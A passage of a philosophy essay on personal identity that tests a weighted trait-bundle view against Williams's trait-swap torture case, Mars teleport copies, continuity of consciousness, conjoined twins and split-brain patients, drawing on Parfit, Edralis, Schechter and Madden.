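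Williams accepts that some fears depend on our traits. A man who is terrified of heights has much less reason to dread being on a mountain if he will lose his phobia before he gets there. The weighted bundle can explain this, because how bad an event will be for a later person depends partly on what that person is like, but torture would hurt almost anyone, whatever their traits.

Suppose surgeons will replace all of Anna's traits with Ben's tonight, and someone will then torture the woman who wakes up in her bed. Under the causal formula, that woman scores 0 as a continuation of Anna. This implies that Anna should be no more afraid than if the victim were a stranger, but it is hard to imagine this reassuring her.

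### Which copy to expect

Commenters on plex's post raised this question. One asked what he would experience if a machine made a copy of him on Mars and scientists shot the original on Earth a few minutes later. He wanted to know whether he would wake up on Mars, be shot and experience nothing more, or be shot and then find himself on Mars.

He also gave a practical version. Suppose you are stranded on Mars with $100,000 in a bank on Earth. You can spend it on a rescue mission with a 10% chance of success, or on a machine that will create a copy of you on Earth and leave you on Mars. If you have an even chance of waking up as the copy, you should choose the machine, but if you have no chance of that, you should choose the rescue mission.

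A similarity score can't determine where the original man will find himself, because the man on Mars and the copy on Earth both score 1. Capping the total at 1 would give each of them 0.5, but that would only measure how much each counts as him. In another exchange, plex said that he wasn't trying to address subjective experience directly.

The commenter also considered making a hundred copies to improve his chances of becoming one. But he noticed that the man on Mars would always say it hadn't worked, and every copy on Earth would say it had. So nobody could gather evidence about the chance of becoming a copy, which is some reason to doubt that there is any such chance.

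### Is the fear a good guide?

A defender can say that Williams's second story is misleading. plex suggests that we evolved a sense of identity because it gets creatures to work for delayed rewards. If so, it evolved among creatures whose traits were never separated from their bodies, and we shouldn't trust it when a machine separates them.

Anna's ability to imagine tomorrow's pain from the inside also proves little about whose pain it will be. Madden gives the example of a mother who comes home and finds that her children opened the door without checking who was there. She tells them, "I could have been the wolf!" She means that the thing in the doorway might have been a wolf, not that she might have turned into one. Similarly, when we imagine *being* Spinoza, we may only be imagining Spinoza's point of view. Anna may be imagining a pain without having any reason to think it will be hers.

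But if our reactions are unreliable here because the case is so unfamiliar, we should also distrust the thought that A wakes up in B's body. That thought is one of the main reasons for basing identity on psychology.

Parfit replies that the question is empty, as in the Combined Spectrum. On his view, once Anna knows what the surgeons will do and how much the woman in her bed will suffer, there is nothing further to expect. Edralis, in *Mineness and personal identity*, agrees that a question about *persons* can be empty, because we draw the boundaries of persons wherever it is useful, but holds that an experience either will be mine or won't. For Edralis, all of a subject's experiences share a quality of "mineness", which could survive the loss of every memory, since we can conceive of being reborn without any.

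Edralis also accepts that we have no way to check whether today's mineness is the same as yesterday's, so mineness has the same weakness as a soul that could be replaced without anyone noticing. And if imagining a point of view doesn't show whose it is, our ability to imagine being reborn is weak evidence too. Parfit has the better case, but his reply doesn't settle whether Anna should be afraid. She still has to decide which of the facts she cares about, and she may care more about the brain that will be in pain than about the traits it will have lost.

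A third reply adds continuity of consciousness to the bundle. If Anna stayed awake while the surgeons changed her traits one by one, a single stream of experience would lead from her present thoughts to the pain. But the stream can't be just another weighted item. If it had a weight of 0.2, the victim would be Anna to degree 0.2, and Anna should presumably be a fifth as worried as usual. Yet if the stream is enough to make the torture hers at all, the torture is entirely hers. Continuity of consciousness would then have to be a condition for being Anna, and her traits would only describe what she is like.

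The stream of consciousness also stops in dreamless sleep, so a defender would have to appeal to a lasting capacity for consciousness. As far as we know, that capacity depends on a living brain, and Parfit's Combined Spectrum shows that surgeons could also replace the brain gradually.

### Two heads and two hemispheres

Based on these arguments, three things could unite a person's traits. One is *causal organisation*, in which the traits work together to control one agent's behaviour. Another is *co-consciousness*, the relation between experiences that are parts of a single larger experience, as when you see a face and hear a voice at the same time. The third is that the traits belong to one living body. The three nearly always occur together, but in some real people they do not.

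Abigail and Brittany Hensel are conjoined twins who have two heads and, roughly speaking, one body. Each has her own brain, speaks for herself and controls one arm. They have separate names and driving licences, and it is very hard to believe that they are one person. Causal organisation and co-consciousness both give the right number, two, because each brain supports its own unified set of thoughts and experiences. Comparing their traits would not give that number, because two such twins would still be two people however alike they were.

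The Hensels count as only one living body by the usual biological tests. They have a single circulatory system, and the parts of their body tolerate one another immunologically and work together to keep it alive. Madden suggests that these tests are incomplete because an animal is also a unit that senses and acts. The Hensels may then be two animals joined in one larger organism, just as two countries with their own governments can belong to one free-trade area. This gives the right number, two, but largely by counting nervous systems, so the answer depends heavily on causal organisation.

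In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut connections between the two halves of the brain to stop seizures from spreading. The patients behave normally most of the time. But if experimenters show an object only on a patient's left side, he says that he sees nothing, while his left hand may draw it correctly. If they then show him the drawing on his right side and ask why he drew it, he is likely to make up a reason. The patients also do no better than chance at telling whether two objects on opposite sides match.

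There seem to be two subjects if we count by co-consciousness, at least during the tests, but there is only one living body. Causal organisation gives no clear answer, because the two halves normally cooperate but can fail to share information and intentions. The similarity score doesn't help either, because both halves have the same past and much the same character, so they would probably match closely whether they made up one person or two.

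Elizabeth Schechter argues that there are two thinkers, each consisting of the whole animal except for one half of the brain. Madden objects that if surgeons later removed the right half, the animal would shrink to the same parts as the thinker that had never included that half, and there would then be two thinkers in exactly the same place.

Madden prefers to say that there is one subject who isn't working properly. On this account, something is a mental state because of the job it is *supposed* to do, and the human brain evolved to coordinate a whole animal. The surgery makes the brain worse at this job without giving it a different one. If thick fog divides a football team, the players in each half may play well together, but they are all still one team. The patient may intend something with one half of his brain and not with the other, just as someone can wave with one hand and not the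 other.

Many philosophers would object that a single subject's experiences must be unified. Madden replies that any two experiences we notice together will seem unified, just as any two pens we see together will be in one field of view. It doesn't follow that every pair of experiences is unified. The greater difficulty seems to be that this account makes having a mind depend on history. If a brain gets its function from its ancestors' success, Johnston's woman from the swamp has no mental states, even though she is exactly like Anna for ten years.

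### A theory of the self or of character

If a living body unites the traits, the animal has them, and the weighted bundle only describes its character. Co-consciousness unites only experiences, and most of Anna's traits are not experiences, so it cannot unite the whole bundle. Madden discusses a kind of owner defined entirely by co-consciousness, much as we can define a direction by saying which lines are parallel. This owner would be nothing over and above the experiences, and Anna's honesty and skill at chess would not help define it.

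Causal organisation gives a defender the best chance of keeping the bundle as a theory of the self, because it consists of relations among the traits and doesn't require a soul. But then causal organisation determines which traits are Anna's, and the weights don't. For example, if she hums while she cooks, the habit is hers even if its weight is 0.

The defender also has to decide what happens to that organisation in Williams's second story. Suppose the same system goes on perceiving, feeling and acting while the surgeons replace its traits. If Anna is that system, she is right to fear tomorrow's pain, but her traits only describe her. If Anna is only those particular traits, organised in that way, the bundle theory is still a theory of the self. But the defender then has to tell her that somebody else will feel the pain, with Anna's body and brain.
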